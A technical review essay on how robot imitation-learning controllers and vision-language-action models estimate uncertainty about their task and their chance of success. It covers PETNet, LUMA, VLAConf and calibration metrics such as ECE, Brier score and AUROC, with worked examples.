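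The mean does seem to identify the task. When Matsushima and colleagues plotted the means for 15 randomly chosen tasks, demonstrations of the same task lay close together, even for held-out tasks. TecNets needs an extra training loss to group them this way, and its success rate on the pushing benchmark falls to 58.56% without that loss. PETNet has no such loss and reaches 72.52%. The random noise may produce the grouping instead, because tasks that require different actions have to be far enough apart for the control network to distinguish them despite the noise.

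### Does the variance pick out bad demonstrations?

Matsushima and colleagues first ranked the demonstrations in the pushing data by variance and looked at the 13 with the highest. Six of the examples they describe are the ambiguous kind mentioned earlier, in which the arm pushes both objects or the distractor hides the target. It is encouraging that the encoder gave these videos such high variance, since nobody had labelled them as bad. But looking only at the top 13 doesn't show how many bad videos had a low variance. To find that out, someone would have to label a sample of the roughly 10,000 demonstrations by hand.

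They also made four kinds of bad demonstration, in which the arm stayed still, the arm moved at random, the table was empty, or random squares covered parts of the image. The average standard deviation was clearly higher for all four kinds than for normal videos.

None of these videos shows an arm competently doing a different task, such as lifting the teddy bear instead of pushing it. A controller is most likely to act confidently on the wrong task when given such a video. PETNet is also poorly equipped to detect the difference, since its encoder receives only the first and last frames. An arm that picks up the bear and sets it down inside the circle could produce almost the same two frames as an arm that pushes it there. Two frames were enough for the pushing data, but the researchers suggest a recurrent network for tasks in which the movement itself matters.

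A high variance also doesn't show whether a cue is ambiguous or unfamiliar. PETNet gives a high variance to a video in which the arm pushes both objects, which a second video could clarify. It also gives a high variance to a video of an empty table, where more videos of the same kind wouldn't help.

### How much does a warning change the odds?

The most important test is whether high variance predicts failure. Matsushima and colleagues trained an anomaly detector, a one-class support vector machine, on the variances from the training tasks. It learned a boundary that treats about 1% of the training cues as abnormal, then flagged cues from the held-out tasks that fell outside that boundary. Success was about 10% lower with flagged cues than with the others.

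If this means ten percentage points, the controller still succeeded in about 63% of trials with flagged cues. The paper doesn't report how many cues the detector flagged, and the gap's statistical significance depends on that number. If the comparison used the benchmark's 444 trials and they were independent, the detector would have had to flag about 117 of them for a ten-point gap to be significant at the 5% level.

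Even a real gap of this size would make a weak warning. Suppose the detector flags a tenth of all cues:

| Cues (hypothetical) | Trials | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 44 | 28 (63%) | 16 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 292 (73%) | 108 |

A robot that refused every flagged cue would avoid 16 of its 124 failures but give up 28 successes. Its success rate on the tasks it attempted would rise from 72% to 73%.

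An attempt is worthwhile only if its probability of success, p, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is the harm done by a failure divided by the benefit of a success. With success rates of 63% on flagged tasks and 73% on the others, the flag changes the best decision only if c is between 1.7 and 2.7. If c is lower, the robot should attempt all the tasks, and if it is higher, the robot should attempt none.

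The flag would be more useful if the robot had a less drastic response than refusing the task. Matsushima and colleagues suggest that it could request another demonstration. They did not test the complete procedure, in which the robot detects high variance, receives a new video and then attempts the task, so it is unknown how many failures such requests would prevent.

### Why the variance need not be truthful

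PETNet's training loss contains only the error in the actions. To see what this does to the variance, suppose the task variable is a single number z and the controller's action is wz, where w is a fixed weight. If the correct action is a*, the expected loss over the random draws of z is

(wμ − a*)² + w²σ²

The second term is the cost of the added noise. It always falls as σ falls, so the best standard deviation is zero.

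This is also true of an ambiguous cue. If the correct action is equally likely to be −1 or +1, the expected loss is

(wμ)² + 1 + w²σ²

which is lowest when μ and σ are both zero. An ideally trained encoder would therefore choose the compromise between the two tasks and give it no uncertainty at all.

The scale of σ is arbitrary too. If the encoder doubles μ and the controller halves w, the robot behaves as before, but the same σ now adds only a quarter as much to the loss.

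Real networks are more complicated than this example, and training stops before it reaches the ideal solution. PETNet's variances did differ clearly between good and bad cues, possibly because training reduces the variance more for common kinds of cue than for rare ones. If so, the warning is a by-product of incomplete training, and a longer run or a different network could weaken it.

PEARL's encoder has an additional term in its loss, which *Task-Aware Virtual Training* (2025) sets out. It is the KL divergence between the distribution over the task variable and a standard normal distribution. For a single number it equals

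½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

This penalty grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the variance can't collapse, and it also fixes the scale. But adding it to the loss in the example makes the best variance 1/(1 + 2w²) for both clear and ambiguous cues, or one third when w = 1. So a penalty of this form doesn't necessarily make the variance informative.

PLATIPUS's penalty, which compares the distribution given the cue with the one given fresh data, suits this purpose better. In the example with w = 1, the fresh data would place z near −1 for one task and near +1 for the other. The penalty would widen the distribution for an ambiguous cue until it covered both values, with a variance of about 1 or more. The distribution for a clear cue could keep a small variance.

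### More demonstrations always look like more certainty

Matsushima and colleagues also gave PETNet several demonstrations of the same task, and found that the standard deviation fell as the number increased. They combined the demonstrations by multiplying their Gaussian distributions. If cue i has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², the product has

1/σ² = Σ 1/σᵢ²

μ = σ² Σ μᵢ/σᵢ²

The first formula doesn't include the means, so every extra cue lowers the variance, regardless of that cue's mean. For example, two cues centred at −1 and +1, each with variance 1, combine to a centre of 0 with variance 0.5. The encoder's estimate now has a lower variance than either cue, even though it is centred on a task that neither cue indicated.

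Another option is to average the two distributions. The variance of this mixture is the average of the cues' variances plus the variance of their means.

| Centres of two cues, each with variance 1 | Variance of the product | Variance of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −1 and +1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| −10 and +10 | 0.5 | 101 |

The mixture has the opposite weakness, because two agreeing cues make it no more certain than one. Multiplying is correct if the cues are independent, noisy readings of one task and every value of z is a possible task. It goes wrong when the tasks form separate clusters, such as pushing the bear and pushing the chess piece, or when someone demonstrates two different tasks by mistake. The fall in standard deviation that Matsushima and colleagues measured follows from the multiplication formula, so it doesn't show that the encoder's guesses improved.

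Useless demonstrations also lower the variance when they are combined. If a video with no objects in it has nine times the variance of a clear video, nine such videos together have the same variance as one clear video. A robot that requested more demonstrations until its variance was low enough would eventually start the task, even if none of the videos showed any objects.

PEARL multiplies Gaussians in the same way, one for each step of experience. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* uses Bayes' rule to explain the error. The belief after each observation already includes the prior, so multiplying N beliefs counts the prior N times, and the correct calculation divides out the extra copies. Suppose the prior has a variance of 1 and ten observations contain no information. The correct variance is still 1, but the product has a variance of 0.1. The encoder could learn to compensate,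 but the right amount depends on N, which changes as the robot gathers experience.

GLiBRL, the method in that paper, avoids the problem by computing the update exactly. A neural network turns the robot's experience into features, and the model predicts rewards and next states as linear functions of those features. For such a model, Bayes' rule has an exact solution that doesn't depend on the order of the data. GLiBRL also estimates the noise in the data instead of treating it as known. If the model fits the data badly, the noise estimate rises, and so does the uncertainty about the task. With a fixed noise level, the uncertainty wouldn't rise in response to a bad fit, as the example of the two points and the lines through the origin showed. The paper's main results concern performance on new tasks and don't settle whether a wide distribution predicts failure.

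*Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Flow-Based Task Inference* (2026) argues that a single Gaussian can't describe tasks that fall into several clusters. Its encoder passes a Gaussian through a series of invertible transformations, which can give it more than one peak. A distribution with peaks at −1 and +1 could represent "one of these two tasks" without making a task at 0 likely. ELUE, a method from *Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Feature Embedding Spaces* (2021), learns how to act on its belief about the task. PETNet's control network receives only the mean, so it can't move more cautiously when the variance is high.

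### Measuring how badly a cue fits

*Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning for Multi-Modal Task Distributions* (Almecija, Sharma and Azizan, 2022) introduced UnLiMiTD, an earlier version of LUMA. Both use the negative log-likelihood of the cue data as the warning signal. UnLiMiTD's training also minimises this quantity, so the signal gets better or worse with the loss, whereas PETNet's variance is only an intermediate step towards the right action.

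Like LUMA, it computes this likelihood from a linear approximation of the network, around parameters θ₀:

f(θ, x) ≈ f(θ₀, x) + J(x)(θ − θ₀)

Here J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. Each task corresponds to one value of θ − θ₀, and a Gaussian over those values describes the population of tasks. A network can have more than a million parameters, so a full covariance matrix would be too large to store. UnLiMiTD's main variant therefore learns variances only along the few directions that affect the outputs most. If the training tasks fall into several clusters, it uses one Gaussian per cluster.

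In the later version of the paper, Park and colleagues tested how well LUMA can detect, from five or ten points on a curve, whether that kind of curve was in its training set. In the easier setting, all training tasks are sine waves, and straight lines and parabolas are unfamiliar. In the harder setting, the training set also includes straight lines, so only parabolas are unfamiliar.

The score in the table is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar task gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A conditional neural process (CNP) condenses all the points into one vector.

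| Method | Sine waves only, 5 / 10 points | Sine waves and lines, 5 / 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| LUMA | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| CNP | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.51 / 0.51 |
| PLATIPUS | 0.82 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.84 |

CNP detects unfamiliar curves almost perfectly when trained on one kind of task, but no better than chance when trained on two. Park and colleagues attribute this to CNP's use of a single vector to summarize each task, which makes it hard to tell an unfamiliar task from a familiar task of the other kind. PETNet also condenses its cue into one short summary, and its benchmark resembles the easier setting because it contains only pushing tasks. Its variance could be much less useful as a warning in a robot trained to push, lift and insert, although nobody appears to have tested this.

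LUMA's near-perfect scores come from an easy problem, in which the curves are clean, their families are very different, and the data are a few numbers instead of video. The paper also includes an image task, predicting which way an object faces, but reports only prediction error for it. The cluster method also discards some uncertainty, because LUMA chooses the cluster that best fits the cue and predicts from that cluster alone. If a few points fit a line and a sine wave almost equally well, its predictions reflect only one of them, and the variance of its predictions doesn't show how close the choice was.

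### Uncertainty about the next action

A robot can also be uncertain about what to do next without an explicit belief about its task. Thakur, van Hoof and colleagues (2019) measured this kind of uncertainty in *Uncertainty Aware Learning from Demonstrations in Multiple Contexts using Bayesian Neural Networks* and tested a robot that requests more demonstrations.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. To choose an action, the controller draws several sets of weights, calculates an action from each and uses the average. It uses the standard deviation of those actions as its measure of uncertainty. The training loss penalizes distributions that are far from a broad prior, so the weights stay uncertain where the demonstrations don't determine them.

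The job stays the same in these experiments, but the masses and lengths of the robot's parts vary. The controller isn't told these values, and has to infer them from a short window of recent states, actions and rewards. It requests demonstrations as follows:

1. Average the uncertainty over the last few timesteps.
2. Compare it with a threshold, which is a multiple of the average uncertainty under the conditions it has already trained on.
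3. If the uncertainty is higher, stop and request demonstrations under the current conditions.
4. Retrain on all the demonstrations so far, recalculate the threshold and restart the episode.

Thakur and colleagues tested the uncertainty on a real pendulum that the controller had to swing upright and balance. They changed the weight on the pole and ran the controller five times with each weight. They found that runs with higher total uncertainty had lower rewards, and concluded that the uncertainty can predict success.

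But the total covers the whole run, including the time after the controller began to fail. A pendulum that misses its balance point enters states the demonstrations never covered, and the uncertainty would then rise because of the failure. A stronger test would predict the final reward using only the uncertainty from the first second or so.

Simulations with a running cheetah and a swimming robot tested the full request procedure. In one test, the first two conditions were similar and the third was different. After two requests, the selective controller had earned a higher total reward than one that requested demonstrations every time the conditions changed, because the latter used its second request on conditions it could already handle. When the conditions came in random order, the selective controller earned nearly as much reward as the one that always asked, with fewer requests.

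This is better evidence for a request procedure than PETNet has, but the demonstrations came from controllers already optimised for each set of conditions, so help was always available and good. There was also no comparison with a controller that makes the same number of requests at random moments. Trinh and colleagues ran that comparison in CoinRun, where random requests did better than requests based on the agent's uncertainty about its actions.

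Thakur and colleagues' controller has to act for a while before its uncertainty is informative, whereas PETNet can warn of failure before the robot moves. But PETNet calculates its variance only once, so it can't react to anything that goes wrong later. A system could use both signals. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) evaluates uncertainty estimates for VLAs both before and during an episode, scoring altered starting images without running the robot and then introducing changes 100 steps into an episode.

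### Newer controllers that learn from a prompt

PETNet has had little direct follow-up, and the journal's page for Matsushima and colleagues' paper lists only two citations. The problem has returned with in-context imitation, in which a large network receives a demonstration as part of its input and performs the task without further training. A 2026 ICLR paper on this approach notes that in a cluttered scene the same actions can be consistent with several goals.

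Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *In-context Robot Learning Made Simple*, call this "prompt ambiguity" and deal with it before training. They specify that the robot should copy the type of action, the object, how it is held and the order of steps from a video of a person, but ignore the object's exact position, the person's speed and hand, and the background. They then collect demonstrations of different tasks in the same scene, such as pressing a soap dispenser and moving it to a tray, so that the robot can't guess the task from the scene alone.

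In simulated scenes with several possible tasks, their controller, SimpleICL, succeeded in 72% of trials after training on 18,000 of these demonstrations, compared with 40% after training on 27,500 ordinary ones. A version that received the written instruction but no video still reached 62%, so most of the gain came from the training scenes, not the video. The video mattered much more on seven tasks absent from training, where average success was 66% with it and 26% without. With the video, success on individual tasks ranged from 50% to 90%.

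This approach makes demonstrations less ambiguous by fixing in advance how to interpret them, but it doesn't measure how ambiguous a particular video is. Each training scene also contains only one copy of each target object, so the controller gets no practice with a video that leaves open which of two identical cups to move, though a user could easily supply one.

Research on in-context reinforcement learning suggests a way to estimate this kind of network's uncertainty about its task. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) describes the theory for transformers trained to predict the best action from a record of experience. Such a network should behave as though it formed a probability distribution over tasks, drew one task from it and took the best action for that task. If so, an engineer could run the network many times on the same record and use the spread of its actions as the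 estimate.

Whether real networks behave this way is an empirical question. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) derives two conditions that a network must meet if it samples from a correct belief, for simple problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. First, the agent's choices should depend only on the relevant summary of the evidence, so three wins and two losses should lead to the same choices in any order. Second, its current belief should equal the average of the beliefs it expects to hold after the next observation. A network that fails either test isn't sampling from a correct belief, and one that passes both still might not be. PETNet's rule for combining cues would fail the second test on blank videos, because its distribution narrows predictably without any new information.

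There is some evidence that a trained network's uncertainty can rise when its input is poor. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) measured uncertainty in networks that learn a task from examples in their input. Epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from a lack of knowledge, increased over the first few examples and then fell sharply as more arrived. Wrong labels raised it. A product of Gaussians could not show the early increase, because it narrows with every cue. These networks don't control robots, so the result shows only that such behaviour is possible.

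### When the robot knows the task but can't do it

The uncertainty discussed so far is about which task to do. PETNet fails in more than a quarter of trials on the pushing benchmark. If the detector flags only a small share of demonstrations, most of these failures happen with ordinary ones. Some failures probably happen after the encoder has identified the right object, because the control network pushes it badly. Even an accurate estimate of task uncertainty would not predict those failures.

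A fault in the robot can cause the same kind of failure. Nguyen and Huynh (2026), in *Diagnose, Recover, Certify*, consider a robot with a weakened joint that its current task doesn't use. Its ordinary behaviour gives no evidence of the fault at all, so passive monitoring can't find it, but the next task may depend on that joint. Their method has four steps:

1. Send short test signals to the joints and compare the responses with those of a healthy robot and a faulty one.
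2. Update the probability that each joint is the faulty one, and estimate how much strength it has left.
3. Correct the commands to allow for the estimated weakness.
4. For each possible task, predict the return and calculate a lower bound on it. Use the corrected controller if the bound is high enough, and otherwise use a safe fallback.

The correction accounts for uncertainty about how much strength a joint has left. If G is the fraction remaining, the method multiplies the command by E[G]/E[G²]. For a joint known to have half its strength, the factor is 2. If the joint is equally likely to be healthy or at half strength, the factor is 0.75/0.625 = 1.2. This smaller correction avoids a violent movement if the joint turns out to be healthy.

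The lower bound is

L = μ̂ − σ̂ √( (1 − α) / α )

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted return and α is the acceptable chance of falling below the bound. For a predicted return of 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and α = 5%, the bound is about 56. If the task requires a return of at least 60, the robot uses the fallback, even though it expects to do much better than that.

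Unlike PETNet's variance, this bound applies directly to how well the robot will do, and it comes with a rule for what to do next. The guarantee depends on Nguyen and Huynh's assumptions that at most one joint is faulty and that its remaining strength stays above a known minimum. The predicted means and standard deviations must also be calibrated, or the 5% is unreliable.

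## Are robots' estimates of their own success calibrated?

A robot that knew its chance of success on each task could weigh that chance against the cost of failure before deciding whether to try. To do this, it needs a confidence that matches what happens. Confidence is calibrated if, for every level p,

P(success | confidence = p) = p

so that the robot succeeds in 80% of the trials to which it gives 80% confidence. Most research on this question concerns VLAs, usually on tasks much like the ones they trained on.

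### Measuring calibration and ranking

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts N trials into bins by confidence, compares the success rate in each bin with the average confidence there, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | success rate in bin b − average confidence in bin b |

Here n_b is the number of trials in bin b. Each bin needs many trials. With 500 trials divided among 12 bins, a perfectly calibrated forecast of 80% would show an average gap of about 5 points by chance, unless the evaluator corrects for this.

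The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts,

Brier = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence in trial i, and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. A forecaster who always reports the overall success rate p scores p(1 − p), so a useful forecast should score lower than that.

Neither measure directly shows whether confidence separates successes from failures, so evaluators use the AUC described earlier, often written AUROC. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half.

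Suppose a controller always succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks and always fails at the other 20. The table compares four ways it could report its confidence.

| Reported confidence (hypothetical) | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 tasks, of which 6 fail, and 65% on 40 tasks, of which 14 fail | 0 | 0.145 | 0.69 |
| 99% on tasks that succeed, 90% on tasks that fail | 0.188 | 0.162 | 1.00 |
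| 100% on tasks that succeed, 0% on tasks that fail | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The controller that always reports 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimate is wrong for every task and doesn't identify the ones that will fail. However bad a failure would be, the controller would attempt either all 100 tasks or none.

The third controller has a much worse ECE but is more useful. Anyone who had watched a few trials would know that "90%" means failure and could correct the numbers. The first controller's estimates can't be corrected this way because it reports the same number for every task.

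Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, split the Brier score into two parts that show this difference:

Brier = E[ (C − η)² ] + E[ η(1 − η) ]

C is the confidence and η is the true success rate among trials with that confidence. The first part of the Brier score measures miscalibration, and the second measures how mixed the outcomes are among trials with equal confidence. The first and third controllers have almost the same Brier score, but the first controller's 0.160 comes entirely from mixed outcomes, while the third's 0.162 comes entirely from miscalibration.

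PETNet's warning has a weakness similar to that of the constant 80% estimate. In the earlier hypothetical case, a robot that reported the true success rates for flagged and unflagged cues would be perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC would be only 0.52.

### Confidence from action probabilities

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tests a simple way to estimate a VLA's confidence. OpenVLA represents each action as seven tokens, six for the arm's motion and one for the gripper. For each token, the network assigns a probability to every possible value, and the robot uses the most probable one. Its confidence is the average probability of the seven chosen values, usually calculated before the first action.

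This number measures the network's uncertainty about its next movement, which can have little to do with whether the task succeeds. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned from people who opened and closed the gripper at random when it was empty. The robot's network would be uncertain about how to move the empty gripper, even though the gripper's position makes no difference at that point.

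Zollo and Zemel tested four VLAs (OpenVLA, MolmoAct, UniVLA and NORA) on four groups of LIBERO tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal and 10), and two compressed versions of OpenVLA on the first three groups. Each of the 22 combinations of model and task group had ten tasks, with 50 starting arrangements per task. The last column of the table is p(1 − p), calculated from each success rate p.

| Model | Task group | Success | ECE | Brier | Brier of a constant forecast |
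|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA | 10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| MolmoAct | Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| MolmoAct | 10 | 77.2% | 0.175 | 0.205 | 0.176 |
| NORA | Goal | 88.0% | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| NORA | Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| UniVLA | Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |

OpenVLA and MolmoAct tend to have lower calibration error on tasks where they succeed more often. UniVLA and NORA show no clear trend, and NORA's expected calibration error is highest on the tasks where it succeeds most often. Zollo and Zemel suggest that the type of token may explain the difference. OpenVLA and MolmoAct use separate tokens for each direction of movement, whereas UniVLA and NORA use compressed codes that combine several directions.

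In all 22 combinations, the Brier score is worse than that of a constant forecast equal to the success rate. This comparison slightly favors the constant forecast, which requires knowing the success rate in advance, while the token probabilities use no outcomes. Zollo and Zemel also compared each model with a constant equal to its own average confidence, which uses no outcomes either, and the Brier scores generally differed little. The variation in confidence between trials therefore added little information about which trials would succeed.

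A robot that reports nearly the same confidence every time can also have a low ECE. When Zollo and Zemel used the highest token probability instead of the average, UniVLA's mean ECE across the four groups fell from 0.123 to 0.049. UniVLA fails in only 4.4% of those trials, so reporting almost 100% confidence every time would give about the same ECE.

### How confidence changes during a task

A robot can often gather information safely before it touches anything, so Zollo and Zemel also measured confidence throughout each episode. They tested OpenVLA and its 8-bit version on three task groups. In all six cases, calibration improved sharply until about halfway through the episode, then levelled off or got worse. The gap in confidence between successful and failed episodes also tended to be widest around the middle. They found a similar pattern with UniVLA.

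The late decline occurs because the tokens measure how sure the robot is of its next movement, not how likely it is to complete the task. A robot that has knocked over a bottle may still be sure of its next movement even though it can no longer succeed.

When confidence was averaged over all steps so far, the Brier score improved as the episode progressed, but the ECE generally got worse. The average confidence was lower in failed episodes, but still far too high for trials that nearly always failed. Averaging can also hide a short burst of uncertainty just before a failure. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) addresses this by using the highest uncertainty within a sliding window.

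Zollo and Zemel illustrated how a robot might use this signal with the task of putting a wine bottle on a rack. Under their rule, the robot would stop if its confidence was in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and its gripper was touching or close to an object. In one episode, confidence dropped sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through, and the arm later knocked the bottle over. The rule could have stopped the arm before contact. In another episode, confidence fell below the limit during a successful grasp, so the rule would have stopped a good attempt.

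These percentages depend on how long the episode lasts, which a robot doesn't know while it is working. It would need some other estimate of its progress.

### Prompt ensembles and Platt scaling

Zollo and Zemel tested two ways to reduce the calibration error. In the first, a prompt ensemble, a language model rewords the instruction 20 times. The VLA calculates a confidence for each rewording, and the robot reports the average while still acting on the original instruction. This method needs no outcome data.

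OpenVLA's ECE on the Spatial tasks fell about 40%, from 0.088 to 0.053, but its Brier score improved only from 0.150 to 0.145. On the same tasks, NORA's ECE fell only from 0.099 to 0.092 and UniVLA's from 0.162 to 0.157, while MolmoAct's rose slightly. Even with the ensemble, the Brier score was better than a constant forecast's in only three of the 12 combinations tested, and only slightly better in those.

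The rewordings also changed the first arm movement OpenVLA would make, though the differences were mostly small. The movement was identical to the one for the original instruction in only 10% to 43% of cases, depending on the task group. The average confidence is therefore based partly on movements that the robot doesn't make.

The second method starts from Platt scaling, a standard correction that replaces a confidence c with

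σ(αc + β)

where σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The evaluator chooses α and β to fit the outcomes of past trials. Zollo and Zemel found that calibration error could differ by a factor of two between the gripper and the various directions of movement, so they fitted a separate α and β to each before averaging. With 100 trials for fitting and 400 for testing, this action-wise scaling consistently gave a lower ECE than a single correction, in some cases by almost 20%.

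A single Platt curve with a positive slope keeps trials in the same order, so it can't change the AUROC. Action-wise scaling can change the AUROC because it alters how much each dimension counts in the average. Zollo and Zemel don't report AUROC, so their results don't show whether action-wise scaling ranks failures any better.

### Can action probabilities identify failures?

Raw action probabilities are very poor at ranking a robot's successful attempts above its failed ones. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues averaged them over time for OpenVLA, UniVLA and π0-FAST and found AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

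The probabilities do contain useful information, but a plain average loses it. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a small network to forecast success from the sequence of probabilities so far. If f_t is its forecast at step t and y is the outcome, training minimises

Σ (f_t − f_{t+1})² + (f_T − y)²

Temporal-difference learning, a standard technique for predicting future reward, trains the forecaster to make each forecast agree with the next one and the last forecast agree with the outcome. On LIBERO tasks that were also in the forecaster's training data, it raised OpenVLA's AUROC from 0.47 to 0.74 and lowered its Brier score from 0.348 to 0.191.

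Another option is to retrain the VLA itself. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) paired moments from successful and failed episodes of the same task, then trained OpenVLA to be more confident in the successful one. On 100 test arrangements, the AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.74, but the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A linear predictor that read the original network's internal features reached an AUROC of 0.64 without changing the robot's behaviour. The test was too small to establish that retraining is better than the linear predictor.

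Godwin measured AUROC after 130 and 260 steps. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* that a score measured at fixed times doesn't show whether the warning comes before the failure.

Some papers also use "calibration" to mean ranking. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a policy and used their disagreement at the start of a task to measure uncertainty. They call this measure well calibrated because tasks with more disagreement tended to have lower success rates, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.71 for three policies. The measure could help identify the tasks that always fail, but it isn't a probability, so it can't be calibrated in the sense defined above.

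### VLAConf and similarity to successful demonstrations

Many newer VLAs, including π0.5, produce continuous movements and have no token probabilities to average. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates confidence from a VLA's internal features, without changing the VLA. The method has two stages, and only the second uses the outcomes of the robot's own trials.

The first stage scores how familiar the current situation is, using only successful demonstrations:

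1. Combine the VLA's features for the camera image and instruction with the robot's joint and gripper readings.
2. Give every moment in the demonstrations a random list of 64 numbers, each +1 or −1.
3. Train a small network to predict each list from the combined features and the step number.
4. When the robot acts, use the squared length of the network's output as the score.

The random lists make it possible to estimate how often a situation occurred. If it occurred once, the network can memorise its list. If it occurred n times with a different list each time, the best prediction is the average of those lists, whose expected squared length is 1/n that of a single list. A low score therefore means that the situation was common in successful demonstrations. The step number matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot should have lifted something.

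The second stage uses Platt scaling to convert the average or highest score so far into a probability. For π0.5, this stage used 50 trials from each group of LIBERO tasks. About 90% of trials succeeded, so only around five of each 50 failed. That is very few, but Platt scaling fits only two parameters.

Separating the stages makes sense because familiarity isn't a probability of success. A robot could succeed in an unusual way, or fail at a delicate grasp that looks just like the demonstrations. The counting argument also doesn't define a score for situations absent from the demonstrations, so on an unfamiliar task the score depends on how the network generalises.

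Huang and colleagues compared VLAConf with three alternatives on π0.5, halfway through each episode. The success prior is always the success rate from the calibration trials. Logistic regression predicts success directly from the internal features, and DeepSVDD is another measure of similarity to successful demonstrations.

| Method | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success prior | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
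| Logistic regression | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

Like the hypothetical controller that always reports 80%, the success prior cannot identify failures, even though it has the best ECE. VLAConf has the worst ECE but the best ranking. With OpenVLA-OFT, Zollo and Zemel's prompt ensemble likewise has a lower ECE than VLAConf (0.028 vs. 0.119) but a worse Brier score (0.165 vs. 0.107). VLAConf is also about 11 times faster than the ensemble, which has to run the VLA repeatedly.

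The way Huang and colleagues define "halfway" may make these results look better than they should. For a successful episode, they measure progress relative to the moment of success. A failed episode presumably runs until its time limit, so its halfway point comes later. VLAConf receives the step number and uses the highest score so far, so elapsed time alone could help it identify failures. On the Goal tasks with OpenVLA-OFT, removing the step number raised the Brier score from 0.007 to 0.097. This could be because knowing the stage of the task is useful or because elapsed time helps identify failures, and the result can't distinguish between the two. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could not calculate these halfway points while acting. Elapsed time is less likely to distort Godwin's comparison, which uses fixed steps.

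Before the robot moves, VLAConf's estimates of success are about as accurate as always reporting each task group's success rate. Its average Brier score at that point (lower is better) is 0.161 for OpenVLA-OFT and 0.082 for π0.5, while always reporting the group's success rate would score about 0.163 and 0.079.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the confidence estimates could guide requests for help. Brief expert takeovers in the 10% of episodes with the highest risk scores raised π0.5's success rate on the Goal tasks from 88.7% to 94.7%, while takeovers in a random 9% of episodes raised it only to 89.7%. However, the researchers chose the episodes from recordings of complete attempts, so this shows what a good trigger could achieve rather than how one would perform during a live attempt.

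### Confidence under changed conditions

Huang and colleagues repeated their tests on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus, the benchmarks with altered objects, positions, cameras and instructions. During execution, VLAConf's Brier score for OpenVLA-OFT was 0.045 on LIBERO-PRO and 0.033 on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 0.165 and 0.175 for the prompt ensemble. Before execution, VLAConf again did no better than a constant forecast for each type of change, with both scoring about 0.17 on each benchmark.

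The Platt scaling was refitted for each altered set of tasks using outcomes from those same conditions, which a robot meeting an unexpected change would not have. The results therefore show that the familiarity score can remain informative after a change, but not whether the old probabilities stay calibrated.

VLAConf must also have assigned a confidence extremely close to 100% to at least some trials that failed. When π0.5 received reworded instructions, it succeeded in 96.6% of trials, and VLAConf's Brier score was only 0.034. But its negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors much more heavily, was 0.94, whereas a constant forecast of 96.6% would have scored about 0.15.

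### Outcome data and real robots

The methods differ in how many completed attempts they need, including failures, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect on a real robot.

| Method | Outcome data needed | Tested on real robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, prompt ensemble (Zollo and Zemel) | None | No |
| Action-wise Platt scaling (Zollo and Zemel) | 100 trials per task group | No |
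| Retrained VLA (Godwin) | 350 episodes for training, 50 for validation | No |
| Temporal-difference forecasts (Francis-Meretzki and colleagues) | Successful and failed episodes | Yes, on recordings from two types of arm |
| Disagreement between policies (Römer and colleagues) | None for the uncertainty score | Yes, but not for the correlations above |
| VLAConf (Huang and colleagues) | Successful demonstrations and, for π0.5, 50 trials per task group | Yes, 151 trials |

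VLAConf's results on a real arm are weaker than in simulation. The last column is again calculated from the success rates.

| Task | Successes | VLAConf's Brier score | Brier of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Put a duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold a towel | 24 of 48 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

VLAConf doesn't beat a constant forecast on any of the three tasks, though with about 50 trials per task, the differences could be due to chance. Its confidence might still tend to be lower on failures than on successes, but Huang and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would measure this, for these trials.

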